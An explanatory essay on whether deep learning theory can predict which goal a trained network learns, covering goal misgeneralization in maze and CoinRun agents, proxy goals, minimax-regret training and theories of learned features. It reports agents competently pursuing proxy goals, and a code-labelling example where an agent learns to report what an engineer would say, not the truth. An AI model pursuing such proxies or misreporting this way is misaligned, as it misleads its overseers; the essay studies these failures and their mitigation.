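# Can deep learning theory tell us what goals a neural network learns?

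## What does it mean to ask what goal a trained network has?

Deep learning produces software without anyone writing out the rules it follows. Engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and train it by running a procedure that changes those numbers until the function does well at some task. Deep learning theory uses mathematics and experiments to try to explain why errors fall at the rate they do during training, why a network trained on a finite set of examples also works on new ones (generalization), and why abilities sometimes appear all at once.

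Some trained networks only label pictures, but others steer through mazes, play games or operate software, and people naturally describe these as pursuing goals. What goal a network pursues is a separate question from how well it pursues it, and a theory could explain the network's competence in detail without explaining its goal. It helps to define "goal" before asking whether deep learning theory has this limitation, because people use the word in at least two senses.

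### Training, and a mouse in a grid

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that four ingredients determine how a network is trained: an architecture (the form of the function), data, a task and a learning rule. The task is expressed as a number, usually called the loss, which is high when the network does badly on the data. At each step, the learning rule computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope and η sets the step size. Anyone who trains a network can record every parameter at every step. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of understanding training to complexity, because all four ingredients are visible but their interaction is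 very hard to predict.

In reinforcement learning, the branch that matters most here, the network observes a situation and picks an action, and a rule that the designers wrote assigns a number, the reward. The network is not given a list of correct answers. It computes a policy, a rule that turns observations into probabilities for each available action. The situations come from a training distribution, the mix of cases used in training and how often each occurs. A situation unlike those in the mix is out of distribution. The trained network will still act in such situations, and most of the interest is in what it does there.

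The standard toy example is a mouse looking for cheese. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) uses an early version, a maze with the cheese always in the upper right corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) moves the cheese to the top left and occasionally puts it elsewhere. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) simplifies the problem enough to write it out in full. The grid is 13 by 13 cells, with a wall around the edge and 11 by 11 open cells inside. The mouse occupies one open cell and the cheese another. The network receives three layers of ones and zeros, marking the walls, the mouse and the cheese, and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left and right.

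Reaching the cheese earns 1 and ends the episode. Everything else earns 0, and the episode also ends if time runs out. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the reward for slower trips, so a mouse that arrives after T steps receives γ^(T−1). If γ is 0.95, for example, a ten-step trip earns 0.63 and a twenty-step trip earns 0.38, so the mouse does best by going straight to the cheese. The grid allows only 121 × 120 = 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, few enough for Elliott and colleagues to calculate exactly the best achievable average reward. They can then calculate the regret of any policy, which is how far its average reward falls short of that best.

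The cheese is in the top-left corner with probability 1 − α and in a random open cell with probability α. When α is 0.01, the cheese is in the corner in about 99 episodes out of 100. What might a network learn from these episodes?

- Reach the cheese, which is what the designers had in mind.
- Reach the top-left corner.
- Move up and left, which is closer to a habit than to a goal.

While the cheese is in the corner, the cheese-seeker, the corner-seeker and the mouse that only moves up and left can all take the same path, since running left to the wall and then up is a shortest route from every cell. If the cheese is at the far side instead, the cheese-seeker goes there and the other two still go to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues would call the corner a proxy goal, meaning one that rewards nearly the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but radically different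 behaviour in some new ones. If the network then runs competently to the corner and ignores the cheese, that is goal misgeneralization, which several groups have produced in experiments. The corner-seeker and the up-and-left mouse behave identically in an open grid. They differ only when inner walls form a dead end, where the up-and-left mouse gets stuck and the corner-seeker backs out.

### Two senses of having a goal

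One way to answer "what is the mouse's goal?" is to look at what it brings about. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call a network's behaviour consistent with a goal in a given setting if the network does well there at the task the goal describes. This definition requires no inner representation or desire, and several goals may fit the same behaviour. In the training grids where the cheese sits in the corner, "cheese" and "corner" both fit. Once there are enough grids with the cheese elsewhere, at most one of them still does. A goal in this sense summarises outcomes over a range of situations, so which goals fit depends heavily on how wide that range is.

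This is too broad on its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle. Any object can be credited with the objective of doing exactly what it does. Langosco and colleagues address this by comparing how probable the mouse's paths are under two explanations. In one, the mouse is an agent maximizing some reward function, and the probability is averaged over many candidate functions. In the other, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule with no aim. They speak of a goal only where the agent explanation fits better, and the same calculation then gives each candidate goal a probability.

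The other sense is structural and concerns what happens inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented within the system. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a slightly looser definition, under which a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Its clear example is PlaNet, an agent with separate learned components for the current state, for how actions change that state, and for the reward that follows. PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and scores them with the reward component. If that component has learned a robust representation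 of which outcomes are desirable, a researcher can identify it as the part that holds the goal.

Nobody designed a planner into the mouse's network, which is a stack of fifteen convolutional layers (a type common in image recognition) with a simple feedforward network on top. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far networks like this plan without a built-in planner. They list cases where parts of a planner emerged without anyone designing them, such as a car-racing agent that learned to predict the results of its actions as a by-product of ordinary reward training.

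A network can easily have a goal in one sense but not the other. Suppose two networks both take a shortest route to the cheese in all 14,520 arrangements. The first contains, in effect, a table with an arrow for each arrangement. In the second, some pattern of activity marks the position of the cheese, and the rest of the network works out a route to it. Nobody could tell them apart by watching them on the open grid. *Behavior versus structure*, a note from agent foundations, a field that studies idealized decision-makers mathematically, gives the simple example of x + x and 2x, which return the same number for every x but use different operations. If a wall were built across the middle of the grid, the second network might well go around it, but the first would have no table entry for the new layout.

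Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that, in deep learning generally, many parameter settings do equally well in training but behave differently outside it because their internal computations differ. If so, a network's internal structure determines how it behaves in situations nobody has tested yet.

Conversely, a network might represent the cheese accurately but be so bad at steering towards it that its paths show no goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason to examine internal representations alongside behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their other reason is that a system with an unwanted goal may behave well because good behaviour happens to serve that goal. They also state that the field has no established method for attributing goals to agents.

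Psychologists can partly get around this by choosing a change that helps distinguish goals from habits. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the classic case, in which a rat has learned where the water is in a maze and the experimenter moves the water. If the rat soon stops visiting the old spot, that counts as evidence of a goal. If it keeps going there, that counts as evidence of a habit. This test only partly carries over to the mouse. The network's parameters no longer change after training, so it cannot learn from a few unrewarded visits and can respond only to what it observes. Moving the cheese is a fair test because the cheese is visible in the input, but removing the reward for reaching it would have no effect.

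*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that calling a system goal-directed indicates only how well a formal model fits it. This is a reasonable objection to saying that a network "has" a goal, but it matters much less for predicting behaviour. The corner model and the cheese model predict different positions for the mouse twenty steps after someone moves the cheese, and we can observe where it goes.

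### Why the reward is not the goal

The mouse's training shows why we can't conclude that the network's goal is the cheese, or the reward itself, just because the designers wrote a reward for reaching cheese.

Elliott and colleagues train with a simple method called REINFORCE. The network plays a batch of episodes, and for every move it made, the method adjusts the parameters to make that move more probable in that situation, in proportion to the reward the mouse collected from then on. The reward has no other role. The network never observes it, since the input has layers for walls, mouse and cheese but none for the score. If the mouse runs to the corner while the cheese is elsewhere, it earns 0, so the method multiplies the adjustment by 0 and the episode leaves the parameters unchanged, with no penalty for choosing the corner. Only episodes in which the mouse found the cheese somewhere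 else can train the network away from the corner, and with α at 0.01 those are scarce.

Alex Turner (2022) generalizes this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that there is no reason to expect those computations to be about reward. The fact that training selects for high reward doesn't show that they are. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, then selecting for reward selects equally strongly for reaching red things. Likewise, if the object is always in the top left, training selects equally strongly for going there. Hubinger and colleagues make the same distinction between what a system is optimized to do and what it optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything.

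Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the world. Even this limited argument is disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, reports that the writer Gwern argued the opposite for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The choice of algorithm could matter. PlaNet, for example, scores plans by predicted reward, so it contains something close to the reward, which guides its actions. The mouse's network doesn't work that way, and Turner's description looks right for it. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the success metric that shapes a system from the target states the system then steers towards. Only the steering continues after training, so deleting the scoring rule then would not change how the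 mouse behaves.

### What each theory measures

Simon and colleagues say that the emerging theory of deep learning seeks mainly to describe coarse aggregate statistics: the loss, the error on new data, how fast both fall, and how these depend on network size and the amount of data. Elliott and colleagues add a measure of how complex a solution is and look for phase transitions, which are short stretches of training in which regret drops sharply from one plateau to the next. None of these quantities describes what goal the network has learned.

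If we rotated the whole set-up by half a turn, the cheese would nearly always lie in the bottom-right corner. The regret curve, the complexity and the timing of the transitions should all stay much the same on average, because only the orientation of the problem has changed. But the mouse that used to run to the top left would now run to the bottom right. Anyone watching the mouse would see this difference, but it would not show up in a plot of regret against training time.

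That does not prove that the theory is incapable. Data is one of its four ingredients, and the corner is in the data. Perhaps theorists have calculated other things so far.

Agent theory studies idealized decision-makers, whatever they are made of. It starts from beliefs, preferences and choices, treats the goal as a basic notion, and specifies exactly what a goal amounts to. Abel and Ho argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because such numbers get their meaning from the preferences they represent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved the classical result that if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, a utility function represents them, and that function is unique except for its scale and zero point. Assigning 1 to cheese and 0 to no cheese therefore represents the same preference as assigning 107 and 7.

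Behaviour depends on beliefs as much as on goals. If the cheese is hidden from view, a mouse that prefers cheese and believes it is usually in the corner will run to the corner, just like a mouse that prefers corners. Agent theory can describe how different goals produce the same behaviour here, but it mostly lacks an account of where preferences come from. Abel and Ho remark that goals are typically taken as fixed. The theory leaves out gradient steps and training distributions, although some results, called selection theorems, do derive conclusions about inner structure from good performance.

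### Ranking, naming and reading

"Can theory tell what goal a network learns?" bundles together three tasks of very different difficulty.

To rank possible goals, someone first lists the candidates (cheese, corner, up-and-left), and the theory then has to order them by how likely a given network and training set-up is to produce each one. For example, it might predict that if the cheese is in the corner 99 times in 100 during training, networks with a given architecture will more often learn to seek the corner than the cheese. One can test this by training fifty networks and counting how many seek each.

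Naming means stating the goal before training with no list to choose from. Given the architecture, the grid, the reward and the learning rule, the theory would have to produce "it will run to the cell at the top left where two walls meet", with no mention of corners in its inputs. This is much harder than ranking, because the list in the ranking task supplies more of the answer than it seems to. People wrote it after looking at the grid and thinking about what a mouse might do there, and even then they miss possible goals. In a related game, where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, Langosco and colleagues proposed that their agent had learned to move right, then had to weigh this against the possibility that it was heading for a tall, left-facing wall, which also fitted.

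Reading a goal starts instead with a finished network, and a researcher could succeed at it with no theory of training. An answer might be that the network heads for the corner, that a particular pattern of activity marks the corner's position, and that altering the pattern sends the mouse elsewhere. Finding this out is mostly a job for mechanistic interpretability, the work of taking trained networks apart to see how they compute. Simon and colleagues compare that work to biology and their own subject to physics.

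## Why do the reward and the training data not settle which goal is learned?

If the mouse trains with α set to 0, the cheese sits in the top-left corner in every episode. The mouse then reaches the cheese exactly when it reaches the corner, so a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker can make the same moves and collect the same reward in every episode. The learning rule receives no other information, so more episodes of the same kind would not distinguish the two goals.

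The reward also does not push a network from one goal to the other once it has learned either. When a mouse reliably takes the shortest route, no small change to the network's parameters would increase its reward, so the training updates average out to almost nothing. Which goal the network learns therefore depends on the architecture, the learning rule, the random initial parameters, and perhaps how simple each policy is for the network to compute. People who try to infer a goal from behaviour face a related problem, because different goals can produce the same behaviour.

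### A proof that ambiguity permits the wrong goal

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this observation into a short proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The paper is mainly about training an AI system to report honestly what it believes, but its lemma about goals applies to training in general. They describe an environment as a set of random variables linked by cause and effect, together with an agent's decisions and a utility function that scores the outcomes. The same environment can run under many distributions. In the mouse's grid, for example, one distribution always puts the cheese in the corner and another scatters it.

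An agent, in this formalism, is a rule that returns a policy for each distribution. It is "robustly capable" on a set of distributions if, for every one of them, the policy it returns gets the highest possible expected utility. Let U be the utility the developers train on and U′ some other utility. Three definitions then set up the result:

- The training environment is ambiguous between U and U′ if, under every training distribution, exactly the same policies are optimal for both.
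- U′ diverges substantially from U if there is some distribution under which every policy that is optimal for U′ scores far below the best possible on U.
- An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it is robustly capable with respect to U in training, but on new distributions it is robustly capable with respect to some U′ and scores very badly on U.

Suppose a training strategy, meaning a choice of training utility, data and algorithm, may output any agent that is robustly capable in training. Then, by Lemma 1, if the training environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent U′, the strategy may output an agent that misgeneralizes its goal. Friedl and colleagues prove this by considering an agent that is optimal for U′ under every distribution, including those absent from training. In the mouse's case, this is a perfect corner-seeker. Because the environment is ambiguous, everything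 this agent does in training is also optimal for U, so the strategy may output it. But since U and U′ diverge, the agent does very badly by U under some distribution.

The proof uses only half of the ambiguity condition, that every policy optimal for U′ in training is also optimal for U. The reverse need not hold. For example, "reach the corner by running left first and then up" is a stricter goal than reaching the cheese, since going up first reaches the cheese just as well. Training with the cheese in the corner never penalizes the stricter goal, so it could survive training too.

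The lemma depends mainly on the assumption that the strategy may output any robustly capable agent. Friedl and colleagues call such a strategy indifferent, and their formal definition includes the words "for all the developers know", so the lemma is partly about the developers' ignorance. A real training run is not indifferent, because a given network and learning rule reach some solutions far more readily than others. If a theorist could prove that a certain network never becomes a corner-seeker, the assumption would fail for that network and the lemma wouldn't apply. The lemma also gives no probabilities. An outcome that "may" happen could occur in half of all runs or in one run in a billion. The lemma does rule out inferring the intended goal from a correct reward and perfect training performance alone, without a premise about inductive bias.

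An example from the same paper shows that this problem can arise even without careless reward design. A human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an agent learns to predict the labels. If the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" do equally well in training. They give different answers only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer also makes mistakes during training, of a kind the agent can learn to predict, the ambiguity disappears, but in favor of the unintended policy. Friedl and colleagues prove that, given certain conditions on the environment, every robustly capable agent then predicts what the engineer would say.

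### CoinRun and the mazes

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations that deep reinforcement learning can produce such agents. Their best-known case uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the hazards.

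Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was running right or heading for the wall. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going. They had trained two components, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on it. So the same reward and data had trained the actor to move right and the critic, apparently, to value being near the wall. It isn't obvious which of these should count as the agent's goal, although the actor controls what the agent does.

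Langosco and colleagues used mazes to study other cases where the training reward fits more than one goal. In one game, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and agents still went to that corner after the cheese moved. In another, an agent collects keys and earns reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so gathering every key was a good approach. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

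In another maze the goal was a yellow diagonal line. At test time the agent faced a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to cross the red line on the way. This looks like a preference for colour over shape. Langosco and colleagues reported consistent behaviour across several random seeds in each of their experiments. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and here it determines the network's initial parameters and the levels it trains on. If results had been consistent across seeds in general, a theory might have been able to predict a single goal from the architecture, the data and the reward.

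### A thousand mice that differ only by luck

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, revisited the yellow line experiment, training over 1,000 agents and testing them on more than 10 million episodes. They first found a flaw in the original test. The program draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line in about half and the gem in only about 20%. So the agent that seemed to prefer the gem often could not see the red line.

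They fixed this with a 5 by 5 maze that had no dead ends, and with lines and gems in pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents for each set-up, differing only in the random seed. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random. This gap let them check that an agent with an odd preference was still competent.

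When agents chose between the red line and the yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, as before, and several had no preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem, although all of them had trained in the same way. Someone who had tested only with green lines might have concluded that these networks are split between colour and shape.

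The proposed explanation is based on how digital images represent color. An image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. A network can therefore find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and nothing in training makes one choice better than another. On a black background, an agent that relies on the red grid can't detect a green line, so when it has to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek had agents trained on black backgrounds choose between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference.

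If this account is right, an agent that prefers the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because the gem is visible in the green grid and the red line isn't. Across the agents, the two preferences were positively correlated, with an R² of 0.56. One preference therefore accounts for 56% of the variation in the other, which is decent support but leaves a lot unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned something about shape after all. Another result fits the explanation badly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a pure red line, which shows up in only one grid, and expected no misgeneralization. When offered a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents divided about evenly, and the researchers say they can't explain why.

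To look for rare cases, they also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines of a single pure colour.

The seed results are compatible with the consistency that Langosco and colleagues reported, because most of the later agents also behaved alike with the original textured backgrounds and a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect this is because the textures are not evenly spread over the three colours, which makes some grids more useful than others. Whether the random seed matters depends on the set-up, and two different kinds of agent will look the same on a test that happens not to separate them.

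### What is left for a theory to predict

If 100 training runs with the same architecture, data, reward and learning rule end in different goals, a theory that uses only those four inputs cannot predict which goal a particular run will learn. At best, it can assign a probability to each goal. Adding the random seed to the inputs would in principle make training repeatable, but the theory would then have to follow every step of the calculation, and running the training would be easier.

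A probability can still be very useful. Developers would learn nearly everything they wanted to know about that design from a theory that gave the corner 98% and the cheese 2%. A forecast of 50% for the red grid would also be an achievement, even though it wouldn't predict what any particular agent does. Someone has to train many networks to check such a forecast. With 100 runs and a true rate of 50%, sampling error alone typically moves the observed share by about 5 percentage points either way. Rare outcomes are much harder to study. If one run in 512 produces the agent that chases white gems, a researcher who trains 100 agents has about an 82% chance of not seeing one.

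Nobody can train one of the largest AI systems hundreds of times to check how the results vary. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour might be true of that model but false of another that differs only in its random seed.

The study also shows how a list of candidate goals to rank can miss the relevant ones. The original question was whether the agent had learned colour or shape, but a division between red-grid and green-grid agents explained the data best. Nobody had put that division on the list, and it is hard to think of for a person who sees yellow as one colour. A theory that assigned perfect probabilities to "colour" and "shape" would still not have quite described what the networks had learned.

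### Training against an adversary

When the training data fit more than one goal, one could change the data. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how small the share of such levels can be and whether a training method can increase that share on its own. They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does noticeably worse on the true goal than the best possible policy. For the mouse, nearly all of these levels have the cheese away from the corner.

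Their Theorem 1 extends the earlier argument from exact ties to near ties. The theorem assumes that rewards are scaled so that no episode is worth more than 1, and that training finds some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. A policy that always pursues the proxy gets the best possible reward on ordinary levels and falls short by at most 1 on each distinguishing level. If distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, its average reward is at most α below the best, so training could produce this policy whenever α is no bigger than ε. For example, training could produce the corner-seeker if 1% of levels are distinguishing and ε is 0.01. Like Lemma 1, the theorem shows only that this outcome is possible and does not account for inductive bias.

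The remedy is to train for the worst case instead of the average. An adversary, in practice another part of the training program, searches for the levels where the current policy has the highest regret. If the mouse seeks the corner, the adversary chooses levels with the cheese far from the corner, where the mouse earns little but could have earned a lot. The mouse trains on those levels until it adapts, and then the adversary searches for new weaknesses. The ideal end point is the minimax regret policy, which has the smallest worst-case regret.

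An adversary that looked for low reward instead of high regret would be less useful, because it could fill the training set with mazes where walls make the cheese unreachable. Regret in such a maze is zero, since even the best possible policy gets no reward.

By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the minimax optimum also earns within ε of the best possible true reward in deployment, whatever mix of levels it meets there, provided the adversary could have chosen those levels too. The proof takes a few lines:

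1. The policy's regret in deployment can't exceed its regret against the worst mix of levels.
2. Its regret against the worst mix is within ε of the smallest value that any policy can achieve.
3. That smallest value is zero. The policy observes the whole level, so a single policy can do the best thing in every one of them.

The theorem doesn't depend on the architecture or on how simple the proxy is, and nobody has to know in advance what the proxy might be. However, it applies to a policy that has nearly reached the optimum, and it doesn't guarantee that a training method will produce one.

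Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, from 0.001% to 10%, in three maze tasks. In two of them, cheese in the corner and a version of keys and chests, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels produced the proxy goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually sits on a dish and the proxy is to reach the dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% from CoinRun is therefore not a safe share in general.

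The regret-based methods keep a stock of levels, estimate the policy's regret on each and train on those with the highest estimates. ACCEL, the more advanced method, also randomly edits these levels to make similar ones. In the task where the cheese is usually in the corner, ordinary training failed when 1% of levels were distinguishing, but all the regret-based methods produced cheese-seekers. The strongest version, ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best achievable reward, learned the intended goal in all three tasks at every positive share tested, including 0.001%, or one distinguishing level in 100,000.

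That exact calculation comes from an algorithm that solves the maze, and most real tasks have no such algorithm. The usual substitute estimates regret as the highest reward the agent has ever got in a level minus the reward it gets now. This estimate failed badly in keys and chests, where ACCEL using it did worse than ordinary training. An agent there rarely does well by chance in a level with few chests, so its best result is low, the estimated regret is low, and the adversary passes over the levels that matter. The methods also have trouble if distinguishing levels never come up, unless the random edits can create them.

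### Goals nobody thought to tell apart

In a domain like the mazes, this removes much of the need for prediction. The designers can generate every kind of level they care about and know the correct reward in each, so with a strong enough adversary they don't need to know whether the network is inclined towards corners. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state two conditions for this, and both are hard to meet outside a simulator.

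Training on the distinguishing levels helps only if the reward is reliable on them. In the code-labelling example it isn't, because the cases that separate "correct" from "what the engineer would say" are the cases the engineer gets wrong. Adding them to the training set with the engineer's labels would reward the wrong goal. An adversary could make this worse by choosing more of these cases, since an honest agent would score badly on them. More computing power for the search doesn't help, because someone has to know the right answer.

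The other condition is that the level generator can produce the levels that distinguish the goals. Suppose a deployed mouse might encounter a plastic model of cheese, but the generator has no plastic cheese in it. Then "reach the cheese" and "reach the cheese-shaped thing" earn the same reward in every level the adversary can build, and a mouse with either goal has zero regret. Theorem 2 remains true because it covers only the levels in the generator, but a person decided what to put there. The colour study gives reason to doubt that people will include the right levels. A generator that varied the walls and the line's position but always kept the line yellow would never have separated the red-grid agents from the green-grid agents.

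For situations that nobody can produce before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to methods in which an agent notices that its situation is unfamiliar and asks an expert what to do. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* describes another approach, in which an agent called ACE trains on the game's standard levels and continues to learn in levels with the coin elsewhere, where it gets no information about reward. ACE learned to go for the coin. This approach still requires access to the new situations, even if nobody has to score them.

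Partial variety can also work well, but the result then depends partly on the network's inductive bias. In their own version of CoinRun, Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and it went on to collect coins anywhere. Those training levels were just as compatible with "run to the last fifth of the level, then look for the coin", but the network happened to generalize the way the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues similarly scattered the cheese in the corner maze over a region around the corner, but their agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. Both changes weakened the link between the reward and a place, but the designers would have needed a prediction about the network's inductive bias to know beforehand which would be enough.

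## Has deep learning theory ever predicted the meaning of what a network learns?

A theory that could tell designers in advance whether the mouse will seek the cheese or the corner would have to predict something about cheese and corners, as well as how fast regret will fall. Theorists doubt that they can do this alone.

### What theorists expect their theory to cover

Simon and colleagues call the emerging theory "learning mechanics". They expect it to characterize the training process, the hidden representations (patterns of activity inside the network), the final parameters and the network's performance. They point to five bodies of work as evidence that such a theory is on its way:

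- Idealized settings that people can solve exactly, such as networks without any nonlinear steps.
- Limits that simplify the mathematics. An infinitely wide network, for example, either barely changes its internal representations during training or adapts them to the data, depending on how large its outputs are at the start.
- Simple empirical laws. The error of a large network falls as a power of the amount of computation, the amount of data and the number of parameters.
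- Theories of hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose by hand, such as the step size. Engineers can now tune some of these on a small model and carry them over to a large one.
- Behaviour that recurs across very different systems. As language models improve, for instance, their representations become more similar to those of vision models.

Of these subjects, hidden representations come closest to meaning. Simon and colleagues mention goals when they add psychology to their comparison with physics and biology. They count a model's goals, capabilities and personality as psychology, and describe their own subject as the farthest from psychology. None of their ten open problems is about what a network pursues, although one is whether solvable models could be extended to reinforcement learning.

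They also write that a mechanics of learning will be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own", because meaningful functions are hard to describe mathematically. Nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats given the pixels, which is why people turned to deep learning. But "on its own" doesn't rule out a theory that takes the training data as an input, and a few such theories have predicted something with recognizable content.

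### Animals and plants before canaries and salmon

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) tried to explain why children usually learn broad categories before narrow ones. They studied a deep linear network, which has two layers of weights and no nonlinearity between them. Its input identifies an item, such as a canary, and it learns to output the item's properties.

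A slightly extended version of their example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The canary and salmon move, while the oak and rose have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

A standard operation called singular value decomposition splits this table into modes. Each mode pairs a way of dividing the items with the properties that follow the division, and a number, the singular value s, measures how strong the pairing is. The animal–plant mode has s = √3, or about 1.73, because moving and having roots follow that division exactly and the four individual properties follow it partly. The canary–salmon mode has s = 1, because only flying and swimming separate those two. (These values leave out a common factor that depends on how one scales the inputs.)

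Saxe and colleagues solved the training equations exactly, on the assumptions that the inputs are uncorrelated and the weights start out small. Each mode then grows independently along an S-shaped curve. A mode that starts at a tiny strength ε comes within ε of its final strength after a time

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε),

where τ is a constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. If ε is 0.001, the animal–plant mode takes 4.3τ and the canary–salmon mode takes 6.9τ. Partway through, the difference is larger. After 2.8τ, the network has learned about 90% of the animal–plant mode and 21% of the canary–salmon mode. A network with only one layer of weights would take 7.5τ and 6.9τ, so it would learn both at about the same time. The order therefore depends on the network's depth as well as on the data.

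The equations also predict a particular mistake. In the finished network, three modes contribute to the prediction that a salmon can fly. What all living things share contributes +0.25, the animal–plant mode contributes +0.25, and the canary–salmon mode contributes −0.5, for a correct total of zero. Because the network learns the canary–salmon mode last, it temporarily predicts, in part, that salmon can fly. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children's belief that worms have bones, which nobody taught them.

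They also worked out when a network fails to learn a category at all. Suppose a large table of items and properties is mostly noise but contains one category, a block of items that tend to share a block of properties. The network learns the category only if

SNR × (items in the category × properties in the category) / √(all items × all properties) > 1,

where SNR measures how far the category's properties stand out from the background. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties scores 1.26, so the network learns it to some degree. A category of 30 items and 30 properties scores 0.71, and the network misses it.

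Networks do not always learn broad categories first. If the narrower groups within a category have opposite properties, the narrow distinctions can have larger singular values, and the network learns them earlier. The theory's prediction therefore depends on the data set, as it should if the theory is to predict the content of what a network learns.

The main weakness is that the network is linear. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that it captures very little of human semantic knowledge, and that anything that depends on context or reasoning about other minds requires nonlinear processing. But they show that an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and then individual items. The resemblance to the linear network is qualitative, and the simulation used a small hand-made data set.

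### Predicting features from word counts

Similar mathematics works on real text if one counts which words occur near each other. The program word2vec learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every word, and words that occur in similar company get similar embeddings. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced word2vec's loss with a close approximation and showed that training then amounts to approximating a large table M*. Its entry for words i and j is

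M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur near each other and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. The entry is 0 for words that meet only as often as chance predicts, 1 for words that meet three times as often, and −2 for words that never meet.

The model learns the main patterns in this table, its top eigenvectors, one at a time and strongest first. Anyone can compute these patterns from the text before training a model. Karkada and colleagues trained on two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia and found that the predicted features closely matched those of ordinary word2vec. Each of the top patterns corresponded to a recognizable topic. However, the exact solution requires a particular weighting of word pairs, and in general nobody knows which approximation of the table the model will learn.

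The most striking predictions are about the shape of a network's representations. Researchers had noticed that language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace this to how often months occur together in text. That frequency depends, to a good approximation, only on how far apart two months are in the year, so April and May occur together about as often as October and November. A table of frequencies with this symmetry has waves as its eigenvectors. The strongest pair is a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle per year, and plotting the twelve months on that pair gives a circle.

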